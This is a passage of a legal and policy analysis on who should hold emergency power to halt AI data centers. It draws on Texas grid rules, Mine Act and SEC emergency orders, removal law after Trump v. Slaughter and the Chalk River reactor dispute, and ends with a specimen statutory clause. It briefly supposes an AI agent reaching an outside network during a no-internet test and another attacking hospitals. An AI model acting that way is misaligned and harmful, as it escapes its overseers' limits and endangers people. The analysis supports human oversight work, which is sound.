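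During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas grid operators cut power to some customers in time to stabilize the grid. Early on February 15, the grid's frequency fell below a critical level for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, power plants would have started disconnecting to protect themselves, and the whole state might have gone dark. The operators ordered deeper cuts, and the frequency recovered.

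The grid operators could decide this quickly because they had one number to watch, a known limit and a remedy that engineers had used for decades. No single measurement shows whether an AI system is out of control. A technical board would first have to agree on which measurable events should trigger a stop, such as an agent connecting to an outside network during a test that should have no internet access. For events like that, a duty officer could act much as a grid operator does.

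### Texas's power to cut off data centers

Texas has a law that lets grid staff make some data centers stop drawing power. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit under the state's Public Utility Commission. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) and the commission's later rules create four arrangements.

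| Arrangement | Customers covered | When it applies | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory load shedding | Customers served at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | While ERCOT is ordering blackouts to save the grid | Accept being cut off |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Run the generators or reduce demand |
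| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 megawatts | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay at reduced demand until the emergency ends |
| Shared connection | New sites above 75 megawatts that share a connection with an existing power plant | On ERCOT's emergency instruction | Cut all demand within 30 minutes, without compensation |

The 75-megawatt threshold does not apply to compulsory load shedding, though few smaller customers connect at transmission voltage. The commission may lower the threshold for the backup order if it finds that necessary.

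White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the first major dispute over shared connections, which the commission decided on July 24, 2026. Developers working with Google wanted to connect a 260-megawatt AI data center to a wind farm that already shared its connection with another data center of similar size. They argued that a complete shutdown within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy data. The commission ruled that they had voluntarily accepted this risk in return for a faster connection. It agreed only that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

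This is the closest American regulators have come to weighing the damage from a fast halt at an AI data center. The commission found that the developers had agreed to bear the damage, not that there would be none. A company that built its data center before any stop power existed could not be held to the same agreement. For new facilities, a drafter could require readiness for a 30-minute halt as a condition of approval, as Texas has done.

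The rules are still changing. In June 2026 the commission approved a plan under which some large customers can draw more than their guaranteed share of power if they always follow ERCOT's instructions to reduce demand, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). In August Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, which delayed the plan's next phase. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September the commission adopted milder connection standards than it had proposed in March. The commission dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines.

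None of these powers was written to stop an AI system. If an agent in a Texas data center were attacking hospitals while the grid had plenty of power, ERCOT would have no grounds to act. Under a backup order, the customer may switch to its generators and keep computing.

The Texas system could still help someone carry out a stop order, because it requires equipment for cutting demand and gives grid staff established contacts at each site. Texas's experience also shows a danger that the AI bills overlook, which is that a sudden loss of demand can unbalance a grid just as a sudden loss of supply can. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT has counted 28 occasions since the start of 2023 on which large electronic loads, a category that includes data centers, suddenly dropped by at least 100 megawatts. An official who shuts down a very large facility should warn the grid operator first, even if only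 a few minutes ahead.

### Objections to giving experts the order

Many of the leading experts on advanced AI models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to work there. Japan faced a similar problem with nuclear engineers when choosing the members of its nuclear regulator. Its guidelines excluded anyone who had worked for a nuclear company in the previous three years, or had received at least 500,000 yen (then about $6,000) from one in a single year. Critics still complained that some of the first members came from nuclear research institutes. A comparable AI rule would have to cover chip makers and cloud companies too, because several have invested in AI developers.

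*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes accepting industry ties to get expertise. An industry-funded organization could pay market wages and borrow safety staff from the laboratories to help write audit rules. Each member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors. This may be a reasonable way to write technical rules, which others can examine before they take effect, but it would be a bad way to decide on an emergency halt. Directors from rival companies would gain from closing a competitor's facility and might fear setting a precedent for closing their own.

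The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* doubts that the choice of members can ever make a board independent. It proposes that institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, test models, with long-term company funding tied to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models. This would help a board with the power to stop a facility more than another rule on members' shareholdings would, because members would no longer depend on the company for evidence.

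A harder objection is that a decision to stop a facility is never purely technical. As the earlier cost example showed, the worse the possible outcome, the less likely an emergency has to be to justify a stop. Two engineers could agree that the chance of an emergency is 1 percent and still disagree about whether to stop, without either making a technical mistake. They would disagree about how much the public should give up to avoid an unlikely disaster, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

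The grid handles this better because politicians settle some value judgments beforehand. The Texas legislature exempted critical gas facilities from the new load-shedding rule, so ERCOT's engineers don't have to weigh a gas facility against a data center during an emergency. Congress could likewise set the level of risk that justifies a halt and name the services that officials must protect. The board would then estimate the risk and apply the rule. It would still face cases that Congress had not foreseen, which is a reason for an elected or politically appointed official to take over after the first hours.

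Experts can also be right about the danger and still leave the public with nobody to hold responsible. During the 2021 storm, ERCOT's orders prevented a collapse of the grid, but more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Voters had not elected anyone at ERCOT. Its board soon dismissed the chief executive, several directors resigned, and all three members of the Public Utility Commission left. The legislature then gave the state's elected leaders control over the committee that chooses most of ERCOT's board. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, so people harmed by its decisions generally cannot sue it for damages.

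Texans therefore got some accountability, but it came through politicians, after the event, and the board lost its distance from politics. Publishing the reasons for a board's decisions would help hold it accountable earlier. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, which discusses private bodies that review technology companies' decisions, recommends secure funding, fixed terms, reasoned public decisions and a clear separation of binding decisions from advice. That separation is especially important in an emergency, when a company might claim that it mistook an order for advice.

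### Gadinis's independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the experts should sit outside the government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. He objects that the main proposals for an AI regulator all ultimately rely on an official whom the president can fire. Lawfare published a similar view, that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervising agency to another.

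Gadinis notes that AI companies already publish safety frameworks, test their models and let some outsiders test them. In his view, they lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check whether each company meets it.

He takes his model from accounting. Professional bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". It changed after American securities regulators refused to recognize its rules. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its members work full time, have given up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

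The proposal would not give the board or the auditors power to stop a facility. The board would write requirements and the auditors would report whether companies met them, so an auditor who found a dangerous model could warn people but could not switch it off. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that accounting standards have legal force in the United States because a government agency recognizes them. An AI standard would also need a public official to enforce it, which would leave Gadinis relying again on someone the president can dismiss.

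His plan could still make a stop power work better. A detailed standard would give whoever holds the power a test to apply, and auditors would provide evidence gathered before the emergency. A president who wanted to change the standard would have to pressure a private foundation, which is harder than dismissing an official. But this protection depends on who appoints the board. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, is legally a private nonprofit, but a federal agency appoints its members. The Trump administration gave it new leadership in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

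Congress could not easily solve the problem by also giving a private board the stop power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. A halt of a few hours is less drastic than expulsion, but an AI company would certainly cite the case. A drafter who wants specialists to give the order should make them federal officials or have a federal official sign the order.

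## Deputies, time limits and confirmation by a second body

A statute can name the right holder and still fail if that person is unavailable in an emergency, or if nobody decides afterward whether the machines should stay off. The drafter has to settle who acts in the holder's absence, how far down the ranks the power may be delegated, how long the first order lasts, which body must confirm it, and what happens if that body does not decide. Two older federal laws differ widely in who may act and for how long. The Mine Act lets an inspector on site clear miners out of a dangerous area for as long as the danger lasts. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, halt trading for a fixed number of days.

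### When the holder cannot be reached

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor section 3 of the 1980 nuclear plan names a substitute to act when the holder of the power does not answer. In the earlier cost example, a secretary out of contact on a twelve-hour flight adds $48 million to the expected loss per alarm, or $480 million if the harm runs at $500 million an hour.

The SEC has a much longer list of substitutes. Under a rule reproduced by FindLaw, if the chairman is unavailable during emergency conditions, the chairman's authority passes automatically to the most senior available commissioner. The general counsel, the division directors and the regional directors follow the commissioners on the list. The regional directors are probably included in case a disaster strikes Washington. A substitute's decisions take effect at once, and the commissioners can reconsider them when the commission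 is working again.

The rule does not specify how long someone must be out of reach to count as unavailable. An AI statute should set a time in minutes. It should also require an operations center to place and record the calls, because a deputy who wanted the power could otherwise get it by making little effort to reach their superior.

The SEC can also avoid the search by having one commissioner on call. Under another rule on FindLaw, the chairman designates a "duty officer", rotating the job weekly among the other members where feasible. When a matter is too urgent for a meeting, the duty officer considers a staff recommendation and can then use almost any of the commission's powers, including suspending trading in a company's shares, but cannot make general rules. The duty officer may consult other members individually without following the commission's open-meeting rules.

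An AI commission could copy this system and lose little time to voting. But the outcome for a company may depend on which member is on duty that week, so the other members need to review the decision soon afterward.

### How far down the power can go

If a statute does not address delegation, courts usually let an agency head delegate a power to subordinates. The federal appeals court in Washington took that view in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), but it presumed that an agency may not delegate to outsiders. A bill that gives a stop power to "the Secretary" may therefore let a mid-level official use it. A drafter who wants to prevent that has to name the lowest rank that may give the order.

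The Mine Act deliberately gives the power to front-line inspectors. Under section 107(a), as codified in the U.S. Code, any authorized representative of the labor secretary who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects. The inspector then orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except for a few people, such as those needed to fix the problem. Nobody else may return until an inspector finds that the danger has passed. The inspector must sign the order and describe the danger in detail. The inspector may give it orally first, according to *Imminent Danger*, a 2018 study by the federal mine safety researchers Eiter, Hrica and Willmer.

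Inspectors use this power often. Eiter and colleagues report 1,821 orders at metal and nonmetal mines from 2010 through 2016, about five a week, not counting coal mines. They read 797 of the orders from 2013 to 2015 and found that in 65 percent, a miner had failed to follow one necessary safety procedure. In one case, a truck driver was walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, with no fall protection. The study does not estimate how many orders were mistaken.

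It is easy to trust an inspector with such an order because the inspector can see the driver and get him down in minutes while the rest of the mine keeps working. Halting a data center may cost millions of dollars an hour, and the danger there is much harder to see. Even in mining, it can be hard to judge whether a danger is imminent. The nine safety professionals the researchers interviewed had procedures for dealing with an imminent danger but no systematic method for identifying one.

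Congress gave inspectors less power over dangers that are still developing. Under section 107(b), if a condition is not yet an imminent danger but existing technology cannot correct it, the inspector may only issue a notice. The secretary then investigates, offers a public hearing and decides whether to withdraw the miners. An AI statute could divide the work the same way, with a duty officer acting on listed events and the agency head handling forecasts.

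Larger halts should also require a more senior official. A duty officer might be allowed to stop one job or disconnect one cluster for a few hours, but only the agency head or a named deputy should be able to shut down the whole building.

Whoever gives the order also needs a valid federal appointment. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court gave a man a new hearing because SEC staff, not the commissioners, had appointed the judge who ruled against him. An AI company would probably try the same argument against a duty officer. Having the agency head formally appoint every duty officer would take very little effort and would weaken that argument.

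### How long the first order lasts

The text of section 12(k) on GovInfo has separate limits for three kinds of order. The Mine Act has no fixed limit.

| Order | Longest duration | President's role |
|---|---|---|
| SEC suspends trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| SEC suspends all trading on an exchange or elsewhere | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove before it takes effect, and may end it later |
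| SEC changes market rules in an emergency | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues | May end it |
| Inspector withdraws miners | Until the danger ends | None |

The SEC can suspend trading across the whole market only if the president tells it he agrees, but its narrower emergency orders take effect without his agreement and stay in force unless he ends them.

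A time limit means little if the agency can keep issuing the same order. In April 1975, the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because it suspected someone was manipulating the company's stock. Each suspension order lasted no more than ten days, but the SEC issued 37 in a row, keeping the stock off the market for just over a year. Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, sued, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension because of a single set of circumstances. The Court reasoned that Congress meant the ten days to give the SEC time to prepare other remedies, such as asking a judge for an injunction.

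By contrast, the energy secretary can reissue a grid order as often as needed if the president confirms each time that it is still necessary. An AI statute has to state which of these approaches it uses, or a company and the government will dispute the question while the facility is shut down.

A time limit can also be too short. An older version of the U.S. Code's *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* capped emergency orders at ten business days, including extensions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a House committee wanted 30 business days and sometimes up to 90 calendar days, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001). In 2004 Congress set the present limit of 30 calendar days. If a drafter includes one well-defined extension from the start, a later Congress is less likely to remove the limit in a hurry.

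The 30-day limit proved useful in September 2008, when the SEC banned short selling (betting that a price will fall) in the shares of 799 financial companies. The ban ended after about three weeks. That December the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the commission would probably not do it again, given what it had since learned. Because the order had an end date, the SEC could let it end without anyone having to admit a mistake.

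A short order can do lasting damage, and officials may be tempted to issue one when the legal trigger is vague. The SEC may suspend trading in a single stock whenever it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In May 2012 it suspended trading in 379 dormant companies in one day to keep fraudsters from taking them over. In July 2026 two members of Congress asked it to suspend trading in a Chinese company's shares for ten business days whenever the government added that company to a national security list. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that even a temporary suspension can be "a practical death sentence for a stock". A cloud company might lose its customers for good after a ten-day halt.

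For AI, ten calendar days seems a reasonable maximum for an order that has not been extended. OpenAI's own shutdown in July took ten days from the first alert. A much shorter limit could expire before anyone knew whether the danger was over.

### Who confirms the order, and what silence means

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official who gave the order would also be the first to review it. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. A hurried order could therefore survive without anyone in government looking at it again.

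Under the Mine Act, the operator or the miners' representative has 30 days to ask a separate body, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, to change or cancel a withdrawal order. The commission must promptly offer a hearing, but it has no deadline for deciding. Neither it nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. Congress evidently thought it worse to send miners back into danger than to keep a safe mine closed.

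That commission has five seats and needs three members to decide appeals from its judges. It lost its quorum on August 30, 2018, according to National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018), and lacked one for "the better part of a year", according to JD Supra's *OSHRC and FMSHRC*. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired another commissioner. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) predicted that the commission would lose its quorum again in August. The commission's judges can still hear operators' cases without a quorum.

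A lapse in government funding can also interrupt review. During one in February 2026, FMSHRC's *Lapse in Appropriations* (2026) announced that the commission would handle only urgent disputes, such as those arising from a mine emergency. The commission stopped other hearings and its decision meetings. An AI statute should expressly require the confirming body to keep working through a funding lapse.

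Workplace safety law outside mining has the opposite default. An employer generally does not have to correct a hazard or pay the fine while its challenge is under review. In October 2025, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission had no members and 31 pending cases, some dating from 2017, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). A review commission with no members therefore leaves the regulator's order in force at a mine, but generally lets a factory employer delay correcting the hazard.

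The SEC's duty officer system comes closest to the confirmation that an AI halt needs. The duty officer must report each action immediately, and the other members consider whether to affirm it by written vote or at the earliest practicable meeting. Any member can force a review of an action that the commission has not yet affirmed, and a company whose stock the duty officer has suspended is entitled to request a review. The action counts as the commission's own until the commission decides otherwise.

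Two more SEC rules would help an AI commission. The SEC's quorum is normally three members, but if fewer than three are in office, it falls to the number in office (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). When members vote separately in writing, any of them can insist on a joint discussion, even after others have approved the action (SEC, 1994). But the SEC's rules set no number of hours for affirming a duty officer's decision. An AI commission needs a deadline, and a member's request for discussion should not extend it.

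### What a second decision is worth

Having a commission review one official's decision can combine the official's speed with the commission's accuracy. Suppose the official decides after two hours. At 24 hours, the commission's five independent members vote on whether to continue the halt, lift it, or order one that the official declined. The other inputs are the same as in the earlier example, except that the $500 million cost of a wrongful stop now builds up at $50 million a day for up to ten days. The commission can therefore limit the cost to about $50 million by lifting the halt after a day.

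The official is right 80 percent of the time and the commission 94.2 percent. This gives four possible outcomes for each kind of alarm.

| Official | Commission | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a halt | Continues it | 75.4% chance, $100 million loss | 1.2% chance, $500 million loss |
| Orders a halt | Lifts it | 4.6% chance, $10 billion loss | 18.8% chance, $50 million loss |
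| Declines | Orders a halt | 18.8% chance, $1.2 billion loss | 4.6% chance, $500 million loss |
| Declines | Declines | 1.2% chance, $10 billion loss | 75.4% chance, no loss |

The average loss is about $881 million for a real alarm and $38 million for a false one. Because one alarm in ten is real, the expected loss per alarm is 0.1 × $881 million + 0.9 × $38 million, or about $123 million. The next table compares this design with the alternatives.

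| Design | Harm of $50 million an hour | Harm of $200 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One official at 2 hours | $298 million | $322 million |
| Commission alone at 24 hours | $197 million | $536 million |
| Official, then an independent commission | $123 million | $213 million |
| Same, but the commission follows the official in half of all alarms | $210 million | $268 million |
| Same, but the commission can only review halts already in force | $268 million | $290 million |
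| Official, then one equally accurate reviewer at 24 hours | $323 million | $400 million |

The two-stage design does best at both rates of harm, but only if the commission judges each alarm independently. If it always follows the official, the expected loss returns to $298 million or $322 million. At the lower rate of harm, a commission that follows the official in more than about 42 percent of alarms makes the two-stage design worse than an independent commission acting alone. This is a serious concern because members would know the official had already shut the facility down and might not want to embarrass a colleague.

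Most of the benefit comes from catching cases where the official should have ordered a halt but didn't. If the commission could only confirm or lift a halt, the expected loss at the lower rate of harm would fall only from $298 million to $268 million. Under both the Mine Act and the SEC's duty officer rule, review begins only after an official has acted. A drafter who copies either one should add a duty to tell the commission about serious alarms that the official chose not to act on.

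In this example, a second opinion from one equally fallible person does more harm than good. The reviewer's judgment replaces the official's but is no better, and when the reviewer orders a stop that the official missed, it comes 22 hours late. In practice a reviewer may have better evidence on the second day, but that is a reason to give the reviewer a separate source of evidence as well as the power to sign off.

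What happens when the AI commission fails to decide matters nearly as much as how it votes. If it failed to decide 17 percent of the time, about as often as the labor board lacked a quorum, the expected loss at the lower rate of harm would be about $152 million if the official's decision then stayed in place, and about $273 million if the halt ended and the danger resumed in full. A halt should therefore stay in force if the commission fails to decide on the first day.

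This rule gives the official power over the company, as the commerce secretary had over Anthropic in June. It needs a fixed end date, after which the company prevails if the commission has not acted. Ten days would give the government time to seek an injunction if the commission still could not act.

### Ackerman's growing majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to stop emergency powers used after a terrorist attack from becoming permanent. The president could act alone for a week, or two weeks if Congress was not in session. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of Congress approved them for about two months. The next two-month renewal would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. Ackerman drew partly on South Africa's constitution, which requires a simple majority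 for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 percent for later ones.

David Cole, a law professor then at Georgetown, objected that Ackerman trusted politicians too much and courts too little. Frightened legislators might keep renewing the powers, especially if those who suffered were an unpopular minority. Ackerman answered that judges also tend to defer to the government in a crisis. Under his plan, slightly more than a fifth of legislators could end the emergency after about six months, so it does not depend on a brave majority.

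That answer is persuasive for powers such as detention without charge, which governments tend to keep too long. It is less persuasive for a dangerous machine, because the same small minority could switch it back on. In a commission of five, once renewal required more than 80 percent of the vote, a single member could restart the machine by voting against renewal, and an AI company would know which member to lobby.

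Raising the threshold too early would also lose most of the benefit of the second stage. In the example, requiring four of five votes at 24 hours to continue a halt would increase the expected loss from $123 million to $281 million, mainly because the commission would lift many warranted halts. Requiring four votes to lift a halt would reduce the loss to about $99 million, but would also make it harder to lift one that the official had ordered out of spite.

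A higher threshold makes more sense after ten days of investigation, so the commission could confirm the first order by a simple majority and require more votes to extend it. If each member is right 80 percent of the time, the commission would reach four votes for only 74 percent of warranted extensions. If the investigation raised each member's accuracy to 95 percent, it would reach four votes for 98 percent of them.

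### A specimen clause

The clause below applies these choices to an agency with a director and a separate five-member commission. The numbers are starting points, and a drafter would have to define the listed events elsewhere in the statute.

> The Director may order the operator of a registered compute facility to halt some or all computing there, before any hearing, on finding that a listed event has occurred or is about to occur. If the Director does not answer within 15 minutes of the operations center's first call, the Deputy Director may act. If the Deputy Director does not answer within 15 more minutes, the senior duty officer may act. Nobody else may use this power. A duty officer's order ends after six hours unless the Director, the Deputy Director or a member of the Commission adopts it. Whoever orders a halt, or decides against one after an alarm, must tell every member of the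 Commission within one hour and send them the evidence. Within 24 hours of that decision, the Commission must vote to continue, narrow or lift the halt, or to order one. A majority of those voting decides, and three members are a quorum, or all members in office if fewer than three remain. If the Commission does not decide in time, the official's decision stands, but the Commission may still vote later. Every halt, confirmed or not, ends ten days after the first order unless the Commission extends it, which it may do once, by up to 20 days, if two-thirds of the members in office find that the danger remains. Once a halt has ended, nobody may order another on the same facts.

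The six-hour limit in subsection (b) lets a junior official act at night but requires someone more senior to take responsibility by morning. The limits in subsection (f) apply only to the emergency order. An agency that wanted to keep a facility closed after 30 days would have to use an ordinary proceeding with a hearing, or persuade a judge.

### Signs that a draft has gone wrong

A drafter can find many faults by running the text through one bad night, with the agency head on an aircraft and two commission seats empty. These are the most telling:

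- Nobody at the agency can name the person who would answer the emergency call on a public holiday.
- The draft lets the secretary delegate to "any officer or employee", with no minimum rank and no smaller power for junior staff.
- The time limit is in business days. Ten business days usually means two weeks, and an AI system works through the weekend.
- The clock for confirmation starts when the official sends the commission a full report, so the official can postpone the vote by writing slowly.
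- The person who ordered the halt also votes on whether to continue it. The SEC's duty officer may do this, but in a commission with only three members it gives one person half of the votes needed.
- All the evidence before the second body comes from the official's own staff.

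## Removal, reports and court review

An official who stops an AI facility, or declines to, may have to answer for that choice later. The president can dismiss the official, Congress can demand an explanation, and the company can ask a judge to cancel the order. Officials anticipate these consequences, which affects their original decision. Fear of dismissal can make an official do what the president wants regardless of the evidence, and the prospect of reporting to Congress or defending a lawsuit can make doing nothing look easier.

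### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Members of at least eight independent agencies challenged their dismissals in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

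On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the restriction on firing FTC commissioners violated the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to fire anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. He found that the FTC used that power when it wrote binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued them. He noted that the FTC can make a company obey an order, under threat of penalties, before the case reaches a court. An emergency stop order would also bind a company before a court hears the case, so an AI commission that could issue one would have little chance of defending its members' protection from removal.

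In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court upheld the FTC's protection from removal because it saw the agency's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts preserved only the idea that an agency with "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule, and the Court overruled whatever else remained of the decision. A technical board that only investigated and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection, but a commission that could order a halt itself would not. The Court also did not decide whether its ruling covers specialized courts such as the Tax Court, so Congress might still protect a tribunal that only heard appeals against stop orders.

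The majority also left the Federal Reserve aside. Roberts wrote that it may have a unique position to the extent that it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld a narrow protection for the Federal Reserve based on that history, according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026). The immediate ruling was that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before firing her, as Bomboy explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed* (2026). An agency that shuts down data centers has no similar historical precedent. Congress could not safely rely on the Federal Reserve's protection by giving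 it the stop power, because it remains unclear how much executive power protected governors may use, as Jones Day notes.

The ruling removes a commission's main legal advantage over a single head. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court had already struck down removal protection for an agency with one director, so only members of a commission could still have it. A commission still has several votes, fixed terms and limits on how many members may come from one party. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that a president can defeat the fixed terms and party limits by firing members, and could reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had two members left when she wrote.

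A president would still find it somewhat harder to lift a halt ordered by a commission than one ordered by a secretary. If a five-member commission had voted three to two for a halt, the president would have to dismiss two of the three to create a majority for lifting it. With a secretary, one dismissal and a compliant replacement would be enough. A commission's halt would be easier to block before the vote, because dismissing one of the three members in favor would leave a tie and no order.

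Congress could still write removal protection into an AI law, but a court would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest standing, as Roberts said the Court has done in the past. The president would then control a body that Congress had trusted with its powers because it was independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. Drafters should therefore choose limits that would still seem adequate if the president could fire whoever holds the power.

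Junior staff may not be protected from removal either. The majority did not address older cases that let Congress protect lower-ranking officers, but Sotomayor thought its reasoning might extend to those officers. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that exempts tens of thousands more federal positions from ordinary civil service protection. A duty officer who can stop machines at night could hold one of those positions.

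### The case for presidential control and the case against it

Elena Kagan made the best-known modern case for presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001), before she became a justice. She argued that a president's direction makes agencies more energetic and lets the public see who is responsible. Roberts cited her article for the related point that officials free of the president tend to come under Congress's influence instead. But Kagan had argued that presidential control was often good policy, not that the Constitution always required it, and she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

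Roberts also quoted Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor who in 1984 had mocked the 1935 decision's definitions. In a later article, Strauss argued that when a law gives a decision to a named official, the president may question, press or dismiss that official but may not make the decision. On this view, a stop order would still need the secretary's signature. A president who wanted a different result would have to persuade or replace the secretary, and either would be easier to trace than a private instruction to an operator.

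Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, worried more about industry. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010) she argued that removal protection does little by itself when a regulator faces rich companies that want the same thing and an inattentive public. She gave more weight to an agency's funding, limits on the jobs its officials can take afterward, and its ability to produce its own information. *Slaughter* leaves all three available. An agency head who can be fired but has independent testers and no prospect of a job at an AI company may resist pressure better than an official who is protected from removal but depends on a company's data.

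Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz reached a compatible conclusion in 2013 after comparing the statutes of many agencies. They found no feature, not even removal protection, that every supposedly independent agency shared. Gorsuch gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose governing law contains no such protection, though presidents and courts treated its members as if they had it. That custom now has little legal support. Sunstein's proposed presidential pledge to respect an AI commission would depend on similar restraint.

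The argument for presidential control of an emergency power is persuasive only if the public learns what the holder did. Although voters can judge an order that took a popular service offline, they cannot judge a decision to ignore an alarm that nobody outside the agency knows about. Gorsuch's concern about coordinated power also applies. A company out of favor might survive one agency's investigation but not several directed from the White House, and a stop order would add to that pressure unusually quickly.

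A statute can still make dismissal less useful as a way to change a result. It could keep an order in force after the holder who issued it leaves, until a successor lifts it in writing and gives reasons. If the president dismisses a holder while an alarm is open, the statute could also require him to tell Congress why within a day. The second rule might face a constitutional challenge, and presidents may ignore it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

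### The Chalk River reactor

Canada tested a safety regulator's independence in 2007. The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, was 50 years old and made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use in scans for cancer and heart disease. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran the reactor, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, under its president, Linda Keen, regulated it.

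AECL shut the reactor on November 18 for routine maintenance, according to Daily Kos, a political blog. CTV News' *Fired nuclear watchdog boss wants judicial review* reports that Keen ordered the shutdown, but the reactor was already off when the dispute began. The commission's staff had found that two cooling pumps were not connected to a backup power supply built to survive an earthquake. The commission considered the connection a condition of AECL's license, while AECL considered it an extra improvement. AECL kept the reactor shut, and the commission would not agree to a restart until AECL resolved the problem.

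Hospitals soon began postponing scans. On December 10 the cabinet directed the commission to take account of patients who depended on isotopes. The next day members of Parliament questioned Keen, AECL and outside experts in the House of Commons. The House then passed an emergency bill with support from all parties. The bill became law on December 12 and let AECL run the reactor for 120 days without the missing connection. The reactor restarted on December 16, 28 days after it shut down.

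The government argued that the shortage was far more likely to hurt people than an accident was. *Putting Commerce Before Safety in the Nuclear Industry*, a Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives publication that sided with the regulator, says Prime Minister Stephen Harper called Keen a Liberal partisan, and that he and his ministers assured Parliament there would be no nuclear accident. Keen said the commission's job was nuclear safety, not isotope supply. She put the risk of a fuel failure at about one in 1,000 a year, compared with an international standard of one in a million.

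No accident followed, but that does not show who was right, because even if Keen's figure was correct, the chance of a failure during the 120 days was only about one in 3,000. The government could have been right to accept that risk for the sake of patients even if it was far above the accepted level, as Keen said.

On December 27, Gary Lunn, the minister of natural resources, wrote to Keen questioning her judgment and saying he was considering removing her as president. She replied that he was interfering with an independent regulator. On January 15, 2008, the evening before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, the cabinet ended her presidency, saying it had lost confidence in her. Keen, a scientist by training, had led the commission for seven years. She later told a Commons committee that the cabinet had fired her.

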